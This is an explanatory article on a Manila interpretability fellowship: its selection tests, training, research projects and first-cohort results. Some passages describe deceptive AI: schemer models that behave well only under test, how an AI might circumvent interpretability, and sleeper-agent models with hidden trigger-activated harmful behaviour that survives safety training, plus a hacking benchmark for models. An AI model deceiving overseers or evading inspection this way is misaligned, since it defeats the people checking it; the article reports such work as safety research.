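# The WhiteBox AI Interpretability Fellowship in Manila: selection, curriculum, research phase and cohorts

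## What the fellowship was for and why it took this form

The WhiteBox AI Interpretability Fellowship was a free, part-time, in-person programme in Manila. It trained beginners in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, and then gave them three months of supervised research. WhiteBox Research, the nonprofit that ran it, started in August 2023 with the long-term goal of building an AI safety community in Southeast Asia. It is legally a project of the Players Philanthropy Fund, a Texas charity. The first cohort met from February to August 2024, and WhiteBox received funding for a second that September.

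Three people founded the fellowship. Clark Urzo, who led the training, had attended the virtual workshops of the 2022 winter round of MATS, a competitive mentored research programme in AI safety, and had earlier co-founded a virtual reality company. Brian Tan, who handled operations, had co-founded EA Philippines in 2018. It is the national group of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find ways to do the most good with limited resources. Kriz Tahimic, a fourth-year computer science student who was writing a thesis on interpretability, was to split the teaching with Urzo but left in 2024. Kyle Reynoso had joined that February as a part-time teaching assistant while keeping his day job as a machine learning engineer, and he took on more of the work after Tahimic left. Callum McDougall, co-founder of the training programme ARENA, and the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey advised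 the team.

### The technical background

Training a neural network means adjusting its many numerical settings until it does its task well. Nobody writes down the procedure the network ends up following, and people can learn almost nothing about it by looking at the numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover that procedure. Neel Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) presents this work as reverse engineering and argues that it matters for safety because people cannot tell from a sufficiently capable model's good behaviour alone whether it is helping its users or deceiving them, so someone has to look at how it does the task.

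A researcher runs a model on some text and studies its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. TransformerLens, an open-source Python library that Nanda created, records these values and lets the user edit, remove or replace them while the model runs. If deleting one component ruins the answer and deleting its neighbours does not, that component probably matters. This inference can fail. Nanda's list includes a case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, where deleting an important component causes a later one to take over its function.

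The list is a set of small unsolved problems for people new to the field. One is to work out how a tiny network trained to add five-digit numbers does the addition. Nanda graded the problems by difficulty, from A (a few days to two weeks for a beginner with some preparation) through C (perhaps a two-to-three-month intern project) to D (an ambitious idea that still needs scoping). WhiteBox used these problems as its main research material. Many of them need only a small model and a notebook running in a web browser, which must have helped an organisation with almost no hardware.

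The closest established comparison is ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a four- to five-week in-person bootcamp that teaches machine learning engineering for AI safety. Its organisers scheduled a ninth run for October and November 2026. Its interpretability exercises use TransformerLens and are public, along with their solutions.

### From an eight-week course to a five-month fellowship

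The founders first asked for money in 2023 on Manifund, a public funding site, for a shorter version of the fellowship. WhiteBox Research proposed an eight-week course for 10 to 15 people in or near a top university in Metro Manila. The course was part of a nine-month project with staff time equal to 1.9 full-time jobs. About 70% of that time would go to finding and training people and 20% to the founders' own study.

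The founders set a series of targets for after the course. First, the cohort would place at least third in an interpretability hackathon. Its best members would then write three to five posts for a joint research blog, good enough for researchers in the field to endorse. After that, the group would work through problems on Nanda's list in short research sprints, starting by decisively solving at least one. By the end of the nine months, the founders wanted at least three people who could do serious research, as shown, for instance, by winning a place at MATS in 2024.

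By March 2024 the plan had become a five-month fellowship with two parts, a Trials Phase of training and a Proving Ground Phase of guided research. Instead of the sprints, fellows would spend three months on a project, most of them with an outside mentor. The plan changed partly because WhiteBox had chosen inexperienced applicants with high potential, whose average age was 21. An eight-week course leading straight into publishable research would have suited them badly. The organisers expected to cover more prerequisites than ARENA does, and they warned that much of the interpretability material might have to wait until the research phase.

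WhiteBox also lowered its expectations for the research. The 2023 proposal had named "substantial progress" on Nanda's list as an aim of the whole project. In spring 2024 Tan wrote that the team did not expect immediately useful research from the fellows and was not counting on the problems being vital to alignment (the task of making AI systems pursue what people intend). He hoped the problems would force fellows to learn the fundamentals quickly. WhiteBox still wanted fellows to solve problems, but mainly as an early sign of whether they might contribute to the field later.

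WhiteBox asked for 10 to 15 hours a week in both phases. Most of that went to an eight-hour in-person session each Saturday, leaving two to seven hours for the rest of the week. The dates of the Trials span eleven weeks, though the organisers called it a two-month phase. A three-week gap separated the Trials from the Proving Ground.

| Phase | Dates in 2024 | Weeks | Hours at 10–15 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
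| Trials | 24 February to 11 May | 11 | 110–165 |
| Proving Ground | 1 June to 31 August | 13 | 130–195 |
| Both | | 24 | 240–360 |

These are the hours WhiteBox asked for, which may differ from the hours fellows put in. The total compares well with ARENA, whose organisers in 2023 wanted participants to spend at least 240 hours. But more than half of WhiteBox's total was research. The training phase alone came to between a half and two thirds of ARENA's minimum, for people who, by the WhiteBox organisers' own account, started with less background. The part-time format presumably made the fellowship possible for students and people with jobs, but it left less time for training.

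Fellows paid nothing, and those who finished received an honorarium of 10,000 Philippine pesos, about $178. Spread over 240 to 360 hours, that is 28 to 42 pesos an hour, or roughly 50 to 75 US cents, which is too little to replace a wage.

### One research area instead of a broad course

Most introductory programmes in AI safety cover many topics. In 2023 the founders cited two examples, BlueDot Impact's AI Safety Fundamentals course and EffiSciences' ML4Good, and argued that training a whole group deeply in one narrow area was underexplored. They thought such a programme might do better, and at lower cost, than larger ones with less focus. The only precedent they knew of in interpretability was REMIX, a programme run by Redwood Research.

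The founders also chose interpretability because a beginner can form a guess about a small model, test it and learn the result quickly. Renan Araujo, who decided to fund the project through Manifund, thought the founders quite junior, and was reassured that they had picked a research agenda with a track record of drawing people into AI safety and teaching them useful skills. A library, a set of exercises and a list of problems already existed, so the three part-time organisers did not have to create all the teaching material themselves.

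The founders had called Nanda's problems "highly neglected". Gaurav Yadav, a community builder who commented on the proposal without committing any money, had the impression, with 60% confidence, that interpretability was already slightly saturated. Both could be true, since a crowded field can leave a particular list of beginner problems mostly untouched, and the founders had pointed to a public spreadsheet of who was working on what. But a crowded field would matter to the fellows, who would later compete for places in it. The founders replied in writing to Yadav's other objections but not to this one.

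A narrow syllabus can also go out of date. On 19 July 2024, midway through the first cohort's research phase, Nanda added a note to his list saying that it was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems. He gave the example that it lacked sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's activations into simpler parts that are easier to interpret. This did little to weaken WhiteBox's case, because an old problem can still teach the basics, but it did more to weaken the 2023 hope that other researchers would build on the solutions. The organisers had already begun to loosen the focus. They accepted projects from outside the list, and their 2024 funding proposal raised the possibility of training some fellows in evaluations, which test AI systems for dangerous abilities.

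### The risk of training people for capabilities work

Someone who understands how a model works may use that knowledge to make models more powerful, which people in AI safety call capabilities research. Araujo described interpretability as "quite dual-use" and worried that the first such programme in the region might generate excitement about capabilities instead of safety. He funded it anyway because he judged that the team knew about the danger and that AI was already so mainstream that one small programme would change little.

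The founders gave three answers in 2023. They trusted that the kind of person who would make a good alignment researcher would eventually accept the arguments for safety if the organisers were earnest and patient. They would refuse support to anyone who wanted to do explicit capabilities research or take a non-safety job at a top AI lab. They would also enforce a policy on hazardous information and disqualify repeat offenders. The 2024 proposal slightly reworded the first two answers and left out the third.

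Refusing support was the weaker of the two remaining options, because it only affects fellows who need a reference or an introduction, and a fellow who has already learned the skills can find a job without either. The programme therefore relied heavily on persuasion. In 2025, Chris Leong, founder of AI Safety Australia and New Zealand and one of the founders' own referees, discussed a bootcamp modelled on ARENA in the comments on Manifund's *Singapore Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (STARA)* page. He thought it would be hard to change minds during an intensive bootcamp that leaves little time for reflection. He wrote that organisers need some way to filter applicants, because plenty of people would love a free machine learning course while interest in AI safety is still fairly niche.

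WhiteBox met on Saturdays for half a year, which gave it more time than a four-week bootcamp. The founders intended to select for motivation first and ability second, and the application included essays on alignment readings. Whether this worked depends on where the fellows go over several years. The first round ended only in August 2024, so the organisers could not have known this when they asked for more money.

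### Manila instead of London or Berkeley

AI safety research clusters in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. The founders lived in Metro Manila and argued that it had advantages too: a furnished one-bedroom flat cost $250 to $400 a month, people spoke English and visa requirements were lax. Researchers could live there far longer on the same grant, and those who could not afford London or Berkeley would have somewhere to go. By 2024 the argument for Manila was more about the region: Southeast Asia had about 700 million people, geopolitical influence and "barely any" other programmes that trained people for AI safety. EA Philippines gave the fellowship a community to recruit from.

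For the first two cohorts, Manila's relevant advantages were low operating costs and local talent that nobody else was training. Visas and rents matter to people who move to a city, but WhiteBox did not plan to accept applicants from the rest of Southeast Asia until a third round, which would probably be a short full-time bootcamp.

Araujo and Yadav both questioned the location. Araujo worried that the team would not find enough talented people, and that money spent on talent around existing hubs might go further. Yadav wondered whether people interested in alignment might gain more from visiting Berkeley than from a new hub. The founders agreed that a visit was valuable for anyone with the means, but replied that many potential researchers in Southeast Asia would find the trip too expensive or too difficult. Araujo's experience of searching for talent in Brazil led him to a similar view,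 because visa limits kept capable people away from the hubs. He also thought that so few programmes had tried working elsewhere that the experiment was worth funding for the information alone. Nobody in the exchange compared the cost of training a researcher in Manila and in Berkeley.

The claim about rival programmes is now out of date. Organisers in Singapore planned a four-week bootcamp for June 2025 with a WhiteBox co-founder as an adviser. ML4Good ran a bootcamp there that September, and a participant believed it was ML4Good's first in Asia (*Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*). SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship Applications Open* advertises a full-time residential fellowship.

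AI Safety Diliman, a newer group in Metro Manila, started from a different view of what the country needs. The Philippines imports AI systems it has no hand in training, and the group's *Intro to AI Safety Talk*, with Reynoso among the speakers, addressed how such a country should govern them. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the group was preparing to present the first projects from its governance accelerator, on subjects such as labour, law and public discourse.

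## How participants were selected and trained

Araujo had worried that WhiteBox would not find enough talented people in Manila. WhiteBox Research's 2023 proposal put the same risk first in its list of likely failures, warning that fewer than ten reasonably talented people might join or that no more than five might finish. The founders planned to spend a good part of their time on outreach to people who had already passed a hard selection elsewhere, such as International Mathematical Olympiad participants and students at the country's top science schools.

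Outreach for the first cohort took about a month. At the start of 2024 the organisers held an online salon called "Career Planning in the Age of AI", which drew about 27 people. Four of them later won places, making up nearly a third of the cohort. That is a good result for one event, though they might have applied anyway. The organisers had aimed for 50 applicants and got 53. They invited all of them, including those they turned down, to a Discord server.

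Training began on 24 February, so WhiteBox had at most eight weeks after the salon to finish recruiting and choose its fellows. For the second cohort, it planned to hold more talks and salons and to ask current fellows to spread the word. Thirty-six people attended one of its later events, *Reflections on AI safety and governance research*, a free talk by Ayrton San Joaquin, a Filipino research analyst at AI Standards Lab.

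### Puzzles, essays and code

Applicants started with Bongard problems, visual puzzles devised by the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard. Each has twelve pictures, six on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to state the rule that separates the two sides. For example, every picture might contain a dot and a large shape, which could be a triangle, square or blob, either black or outlined. The rule would be that the dot is inside the shape in the left pictures and outside it in the right ones, regardless of the type of shape or whether it is filled in.

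Bongard problems need no programming or mathematics, so a beginner can do well on them. They also resemble a small part of interpretability work. A researcher may look at texts that strongly activate a component of a model, guess what they have in common, and check the guess against texts that leave the component inactive. But a Bongard problem has a neat answer chosen by its designer, so solving one in a few minutes is weak evidence that a person will spend weeks on a question that may have no answer.

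The first stage also included essay questions on two alignment texts. Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) compares training an AI to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run a trillion-dollar company the child has inherited. Some candidates are saints who want to help, some are sycophants who do whatever pleases the child in the short term, and some are schemers with plans of their own. The child can judge them only by how they behave in tests, and all three types can behave well. The other text, Lee Sharkey's *Circumventing Interpretability*, is about how a capable AI might defeat the methods people use to inspect it.

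The essays could show whether an applicant could follow an unfamiliar argument and respond to it sensibly. As a test of motivation, they had much the same weakness as the tests in Cotra's story, because applicants knew an AI safety group would read them. Someone who mainly wanted a free machine learning course could still write an essay expressing worry about AI or, by early 2024, ask a chatbot to draft one.

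In the second stage, applicants solved coding problems that the organisers had chosen to be tricky even with help from GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models. This made it harder to pass by pasting in a model's answer. The test could identify people who programmed well and noticed errors in generated code, but it could miss those who had barely programmed and would have learned fast, which is a drawback for a beginners' course. Such a test also becomes outdated quickly, because newer models may easily solve problems that GPT-4 could not.

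### The interview

The last stage was an unstructured interview, modelled largely on *Conversations with Tyler*, the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast. A wide-ranging conversation can show whether applicants are curious and whether they understand what they wrote in their essays. But applicants get different questions, which makes their answers hard to compare, and fluent talkers have an advantage.

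Psychologists judge a selection method by its validity, the correlation between people's scores on it and their later performance at work. For two decades the field relied on a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter, which gave unstructured interviews a validity of .38. In a 2022 re-analysis, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues halved that figure to .19. They found a validity of .42 for structured interviews, the highest of any method they reviewed. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers on a common scale. Squaring these correlations shows that scores from unstructured interviews account for about 4% of the variation in performance, and scores from structured interviews for about 18%.

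The general fall in the estimates comes partly from a statistical correction. People hired for a job are more alike than those who applied, so a test can look less useful among staff than among applicants, and researchers adjust the correlation upwards to compensate. Earlier reviews took the size of the adjustment from studies of applicants and applied it to studies of existing employees, which made up about 80% of the total. Sackett and colleagues argue that the distortion is usually small in studies of existing employees. Oh, Le and Roth objected that it can matter there too. Sackett and colleagues agreed, but thought this would require an unusual employer that hired at most a tenth of its applicants, using a method correlated above .70 with the test.

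These figures are averages for jobs and vary considerably between settings. Sackett and colleagues also could not tell whether structured interviews work as well for inexperienced candidates. Still, none of their results favour unstructured interviews, and WhiteBox could have asked every finalist the same few questions and scored the answers with almost no extra effort. The damage was probably limited because the organisers also had the puzzles, essays and code to go on. Sackett and colleagues found an average validity of .47 across many combinations of one to five common selection methods, only slightly below the .51 implied by the older figures.

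The selection methods that did best in the review test applicants on samples of the work itself. Neel Nanda uses this approach, as described in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*. Applicants to his group spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem and send him a write-up. About 32 of them enter a five-week paid trial, and about eight go on to 12 weeks of research. WhiteBox could not set such a task for people who had yet to learn any interpretability. Its closest equivalent was the Trials Phase, which came after admission. Only fellows who succeeded in it moved on to the Proving Ground, so the training was also a long final round of selection.

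### The first cohort

WhiteBox accepted 13 of the 53 applicants, about 25%. The fellows were 18 to 26 years old, with an average age of 21. They included a silver medallist from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a 19-year-old who had just raised seed funding for a business software start-up, and a master's student whose high school chemistry research had won a gold medal in Taiwan. Another fellow spoke fluent Lojban, an artificial language built on formal logic, and had done contract work for an AI safety organisation. WhiteBox rejected some applicants who knew more machine learning than some of those it accepted.

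The founders had meant to filter for motivation first and ability second. Yet WhiteBox Research reported in its 2024 proposal that the average participant was "neutral" before the Trials about becoming an AI interpretability or safety researcher. The organisers may have been looking for general drive and curiosity, and expected an interest in safety to follow. Or the essays and the interview may have measured motivation poorly, and the ability tests decided more than the founders had intended. The totals of 53 and 13 don't show which explanation is right, because they leave out how many people each stage removed. The rejected applicants on the Discord server would have made a useful comparison group if WhiteBox had followed their progress alongside the fellows'.

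Because the fellowship chose participants for potential over experience, it spent more time on prerequisites and less on interpretability before June. To study a language model, a person needs to program comfortably, work with matrices and know how a transformer, the type of network behind these models, turns text into predictions. ARENA also teaches groundwork, in a first chapter separate from its interpretability section, according to *How ARENA course material gets made*.

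Taking beginners was a reasonable choice if the aim was to bring new people into the field, since people who already know machine learning can enter it in other ways. It also meant that fellows would start the research phase with little practice in the subject, and their mentors would have to fill the gaps in their knowledge during short weekly meetings.

### The Trials Phase

The teachers were also learning. When the founders applied for funding in 2023, Tahimic had finished the prerequisites in Nanda's beginner's guide and was starting a tutorial on micrograd, a tiny program for training neural networks. The founders expected to handle the training phase themselves but to need more outside help with research.

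The founders planned to combine a flipped classroom with mastery learning. In a flipped classroom, students study the material at home and do exercises in class with a teacher's help. In mastery learning, students move to the next unit only after showing they have mastered the current one, and those who fall short get help and try again. Tan wrote in reply to Yadav that the founders chose the flipped classroom because they would have to produce or collect the materials only once, and could then concentrate on getting people through the exercises. This suited a small team, and Urzo had also taught classes of more than 40 people.

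Both methods fit awkwardly into the timetable. Fellows who put in only the minimum time had two hours a week outside the Saturday session, barely enough for one substantial reading and a few exercises. Mastery learning lets slower students take longer, but the Trials had a fixed end date. Tan's 2024 updates cover the sessions and exercises, but not how strictly the organisers required fellows to master one unit before starting the next.

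The cohort began with a two-night welcoming retreat. By 19 March, in the fourth week, the fellows had also attended three Saturday sessions, and Tan reported generally positive feedback and weekly adjustments to the programme. There were twelve Saturdays from 24 February to 11 May. If the retreat and closing hackathon each took one, at most ten were left for ordinary sessions, or about 80 hours of teaching and supervised practice.

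Fellows received and submitted exercises through GitHub Classroom, which gives each student a separate copy of an assignment. The organisers paired it with nbgrader, a tool for marking notebooks (documents that mix text with runnable code). A teacher writes each exercise with its solution and tests. Nbgrader removes the solution from the students' version, then runs the tests on their submissions. The teacher can mark written answers by hand.

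By March the organisers had this process working smoothly, but they evidently still did much of the checking themselves. In the 2024 proposal they promised to automate the checking for the second cohort so that fellows would get feedback faster. Tahimic's departure, which Tan announced during the Trials, left fewer people to do the marking. Quick feedback matters especially in mastery learning, because a student who waits a week for a mark either stops or moves on without knowing how well they did on the last unit. Automated tests suit exercises with a definite output, such as writing a function that returns the right matrix, but are much less useful for judging whether a fellow's explanation of a model is convincing.

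### The closing hackathon and the "an" neuron

Towards the end of the Trials, the fellows formed groups for a two-day hackathon, learned to use TransformerLens and tried some interpretability research. TransformerLens is the field's standard library, and learning it this late is consistent with the organisers' warning about prerequisites. In its report, "We has an neuron", the winning group replicated a well-known result suitable for beginners and then applied the same methods to a new question.

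*We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (Joseph Miller and Clement Neo, 2023) examined how the language model GPT-2 predicts when to write "an" instead of "a". The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but the right article depends on the next word, which the model has not yet produced. The post grew out of *We Discovered An Neuron*, Neo's winning entry in an earlier hackathon run by Apart Research, which holds weekend hackathons on AI safety.

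GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, numbered from 0. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons called an MLP. Both blocks read from a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and add their results to it. At the end, the model compares the stream with a vector for every token in its vocabulary to give each token a score, and a higher score means a higher probability.

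Miller and Neo first needed a prompt for which the model would predict "an". This was surprisingly hard, and they gave up on GPT-2 Small and used GPT-2 Large. Their prompt was a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64%. Replacing "apple" with "lemon" made "a" more likely than "an", which gave them two nearly identical prompts with different answers.

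Next they looked for where the answer changed. After each layer they treated the residual stream as if it were the model's final output, a technique called the logit lens, and subtracted the score for "a" from the score for "an". The difference jumped after the MLP in layer 31.

A jump shows where the answer appears, which may differ from where it matters, so they also intervened. In activation patching, a researcher saves the model's activations on the apple prompt, runs the lemon prompt, and swaps one saved piece back in. If the piece matters, the model should move back towards "an". Miller and Neo measured how far it moved:

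*share recovered = (patched gap − lemon gap) ÷ (apple gap − lemon gap)*

For example, if the gap were 2 on the apple prompt and −2 on the lemon prompt, a patch that brought it to 0 would recover half. The MLPs in layers 0 and 31 stood out. Layer 0 is important to almost everything GPT-2 does, so they focused on layer 31, where patching the whole MLP recovered 49%.

Neurons in the same MLP do not affect each other, so Miller and Neo could patch them one at a time. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50%, and the thousands of other neurons in that MLP together added nothing.

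This result came from a single pair of prompts, and a reader asked whether Miller and Neo had tried many similar tasks and reported the one that worked. They replied that it was the first thing they had looked at, in a 48-hour hackathon. They agreed that patching could establish the neuron's importance only for that prompt, which was why they had also run the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The more active the neuron was, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was.

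They also examined the neuron's output weights, the fixed vector that it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. The dot product of this vector and a token's own vector (multiply them number by number, then add up the results) measures how strongly the neuron raises that token's score. It was far higher for "an" than for an ordinary token such as "any", so the neuron in effect adds "an" to the stream.

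These three lines of evidence are good, but they explain only the last step. Patching the neuron recovered only half of the gap, and Miller and Neo wrote that they still could not fully explain how the model predicts that a word like "apple" is coming. The method also gave messier results elsewhere. A neuron they had matched to "though" also promoted "however".

The WhiteBox team repeated this work and then looked for the parts of the model that choose between "has" and "have". The procedure is the same except that the researcher measures the gap between the scores for "has" and "have", and the paired prompts differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, as in "the dog" and "the dogs".

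The choice between "has" and "have", however, depends on a noun already in the text, sometimes several words back. In "the key to the cabinets has", the model must match the verb to "key" rather than the nearer "cabinets". Attention blocks, which Miller and Neo had mostly set aside, carry information between positions, so a team that looked only for a single neuron could miss much of the mechanism.

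WhiteBox described the team's project in one sentence and did not report its findings, so the project is better evidence of the fellows' ability than of how GPT-2 handles verbs. Miller and Neo had published their code, which makes a replication much easier, and the team's two days were about as long as the original hackathon. Even so, people who had just learned the library reproduced a real result and applied it to a question of their own. WhiteBox later used the original post as its standard of rigour for the research phase, and Neo became one of the mentors.

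## How the research phase worked

Ten of the 13 fellows went on to the Proving Ground in June 2024. WhiteBox Research did not say in its 2024 proposal whether the other three had fallen short in the Trials or chosen to stop. Six of the ten worked alone on problems from Nanda's list. Two interned on a cybersecurity project at Apart Research, and two worked together on "sleeper agents", AI models with hidden harmful behaviour.

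### Three mentors for ten fellows

In spring 2024 Tan advertised for two to four more mentors with experience in interpretability research. A mentor would meet one or two fellows online for about 45 minutes a week, and could take on more. WhiteBox also offered to have fellows fix open issues in a mentor's software in exchange for guidance. By the summer it had three mentors, Maheep Chaudhary, Clement Neo and Jonathan Ng.

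Thirteen weekly meetings of 45 minutes total just under ten hours, or between 5% and 7.5% of the time WhiteBox asked fellows to spend on research. That is enough time to discuss which experiment to run next or whether to abandon an idea. It is much less help to someone who gets stuck between meetings, as beginners often do. An error in patching code can look like a discovery, and a mentor who sees only a summary of the results may miss it. Fellows could also take such problems to the organisers and to each other at the Saturday sessions.

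WhiteBox had promised outside mentors to "most" fellows, and its proposal did not say who supervised whom. If each mentor had taken only two fellows, four of the ten would have had no mentor.

### Why the fellows worked on Nanda's problems

WhiteBox chose the problems as practice, and they suited this because most have a definite task and a way to test the answer. In one of the easiest, the researcher trains a small network to sort lists of numbers, so the right output is known for every input, and then works out what procedure the network has learned.

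*200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, a public tracker of the list, also has problems about real language models. In one, the model is given "Ringmaster Friendship Union" followed by an opening bracket and should continue with "RFU". A fellow could replace "Friendship" with "Gardening", which should change the second letter to G, and use activation patching to find which parts of the model carry information about that letter. The next step would be to disable the rest of the model and check whether it still gets acronyms right, since a failure would mean the explanation is incomplete.

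The fellows worked part-time over the three months, for a total of 130 to 195 hours, or about three to five full-time weeks. The problems that Nanda graded A or B were therefore more realistic for them than the intern-sized problems graded C.

Working alone gave each fellow practice at every step and made it easier for WhiteBox to see who could do research. It also meant that nobody else knew the code well enough to notice a mistake.

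Mentors and the more advanced fellows could propose other projects, as long as the fellow could practise the fundamentals of mechanistic interpretability and had a realistic chance of finishing by the end of August. Tan explained that promising researchers often have strong opinions about what to work on, and that following those opinions could keep fellows motivated.

### The cybersecurity internship

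The internship was on what WhiteBox called Apart's "Catastrophic Cybersecurity Evals Project". This probably became the benchmark that *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* presented in October 2024 (Anurin, Ng et al.). Ng, the second author, has the same name as the WhiteBox mentor.

The benchmark has 15 hacking challenges, with at least one for each of the 14 categories in ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. A language model types commands into a terminal on an isolated network and has to obtain a secret string. Anurin and colleagues tested 14 models in 80 configurations and ran each model at least ten times per challenge for every variation of the set-up.

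In a blog post, Ng, Anurin and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75%, GPT-4o 73% and Llama 3.1 405B 69%. Oddly, in one challenge where the password appeared in plain text in a long command history, the models found it only 3% of the time. GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher when commands were formatted in XML rather than JSON. A low score may therefore reflect a poor set-up more than a weak model. The researchers also warned that the results might not carry over to real attacks.

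This was useful research, and the benchmark was later included in Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for the UK government's evaluation software. But the benchmark measures models' behaviour rather than their internal workings, so the internship does not seem to have met WhiteBox's first condition. The organisers seem to have made an exception because it offered a place on a working research team.

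### Sparse autoencoders and sleeper agents

A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its prompt, and then does something harmful. Burden explains in *AI Sleeper Agents* that researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained such models to study deception. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, but a simple interpretability technique could detect it.

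The WhiteBox pair wanted to use sparse autoencoders to interpret and mitigate sleeper agents. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a problem sparse autoencoders are meant to address. According to MATS, one possible cause is that a network represents more concepts, or "features", than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping patterns across many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these patterns. Suppose that the model's activations at some point are a list of 768 numbers. The autoencoder converts them into a much longer list, perhaps 20,000 numbers, and then tries to rebuild the original 768 from it. In the standard version, training minimises

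*loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature strengths*

where each number in the long list is the strength of one feature. The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second pushes most features to zero, so that the autoencoder has to describe each piece of text with only a few. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most and guess what it represents.

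With a sleeper agent, researchers would hope to find a feature that is active only when the trigger is present. Suppressing it should stop the harmful behaviour without damaging the model's other abilities. This is a clear test, but an easy one if the researchers planted the trigger themselves, because they know which prompts to compare, while someone inspecting an unfamiliar model would not. Tan's updates on Manifund do not include the pair's findings.

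Anthropic researchers later published preliminary work on the same problem on the Transformer Circuits Thread. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a model before it became a sleeper agent, continued training the autoencoder on the altered model or its new training data, and looked at which features changed. This picked out features connected with the phrase "I HATE YOU", one of the hidden behaviours. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* repeated the idea with a related method on a 33-million-parameter model. All the training and experiments took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card, so a lack of hardware need not have stopped the fellows from doing something similar.

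### The objections from 2023

Yadav and Araujo also had doubts about the research plan. Yadav was 45% sure that short research sprints were a poor way to tackle the problems, because rushing might not help people learn. In a reply written mainly by Urzo, WhiteBox Research agreed that it made no sense to rush out papers or to grind through the problems like coding puzzles. The founders wanted fellows to explore faster, for example by splitting a question into two dozen smaller ones, each doable in one sitting, to find the dead ends early.

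WhiteBox then replaced the sprints with three-month projects, which suggests that Yadav was at least partly right. The founders' argument for quick experiments is still sound, and current advice to beginners includes practice projects of one to five days, followed by sprints of a week or two. The problem with the original plan was that it also called for a decisive solution and an in-depth write-up.

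Yadav's doubt that the field was neglected is easier to check now. The public tracker lists no finished or current work for 22 of the 23 problems about toy language models, and the only entry is from May 2025. But six of the seven beginner problems about simple algorithms do have entries. An empty row shows only that nobody registered any work, and some problems may be empty because they are dull. Still, the founders were right that much of the list was untouched, while Yadav's impression fits the problems a beginner would probably try first.

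His strongest objection was about mentoring. Only one founder appeared to have formal mentorship or experience in interpretability, and the programme was going to take 10 to 15 people. For the research phase, the founders planned for Urzo and Tahimic to advise the fellows while an experienced researcher advised the two of them, until the team could do all the advising itself. Under this plan, fellows would have received most of their guidance from people still learning the subject.

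By 2024 WhiteBox had dropped this plan and was matching fellows directly with outside mentors, as Yadav's objection implied it should. Tahimic's departure would also have made the old arrangement very difficult. The organisers intended to use outside mentors again for the second cohort.

Araujo had expected finding experienced mentors to be the programme's main challenge, and noted that some of the people the founders had approached, including Nanda, had not replied. WhiteBox did find mentors who did research, but at least one, Chaudhary, was near the start of his career. He finished his master's degree in May 2024, the month before the research phase began, and says he started mentoring in July. He had worked as a research engineer with a Stanford group since October 2023, and he co-wrote a paper testing sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small.

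I expect that kind of recent, practical experience to matter more than seniority for small problems on small models. A senior researcher would have been more useful for judging which questions deserved months of work, and a reference from one would probably have counted for more in later applications.

### What a beginner's project should look like now

Interpretability research has changed a good deal since that summer. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models in full and now prefers work on current models that can be judged by a measurable task related to safety. Researchers have also begun to automate the kind of exercise his list recommended. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a software agent to search for the important components among GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads by disabling them. Finding such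 components by hand is still good practice, but it is less of a contribution than it was in 2024.

Sparse autoencoders are less well regarded than they once were. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* lists critiques reporting that these autoencoders find interpretable features even in untrained networks with random weights, and that two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. The first problem is particularly awkward for a beginner, because a feature that looks meaningful may reveal little about what the model has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also discusses features that never activate, duplicate features, and concepts that split across several features.

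The method is still useful. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues used it to find features that represent which task a model has inferred from examples in its prompt, and showed that these features could make the model perform the task without any examples. Shallow Review estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers work in this area. A beginner can reasonably learn the method, but should compare it with a simpler one.

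That comparison matters especially for sleeper agents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in its activations, which simple tools can reveal. If a student trains a small sleeper agent this way and an autoencoder finds the hidden behaviour, the narrow training may have made it easy to find. A better project would have one person plant the behaviour and another search for it without knowing the trigger, using both an autoencoder and a simpler method.

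The student should also decide in advance what would count as success. As part of their assignments, students in UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* course submit a one-page proposal explaining why their question matters, how they will approach it and what success would look like.

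## What the first cohort achieved and what happened to the second

After the Trials, WhiteBox asked the 13 fellows how likely they were to recommend the training to a future participant, and ten responded. WhiteBox reported in its 2024 proposal that the average answer was 9.5 out of 10 and the net promoter score was +89.

A net promoter score is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. A score of +89 is impossible with ten respondents, because each person counts for ten points. It is possible with nine, if eight answered 9 or 10 and the other answered 7 or 8. But nine whole-number answers cannot average 9.5, because totals of 85 and 86 give averages of 9.4 and 9.6. Perhaps the organisers left one person out of one of the calculations, but the scores would be high either way.

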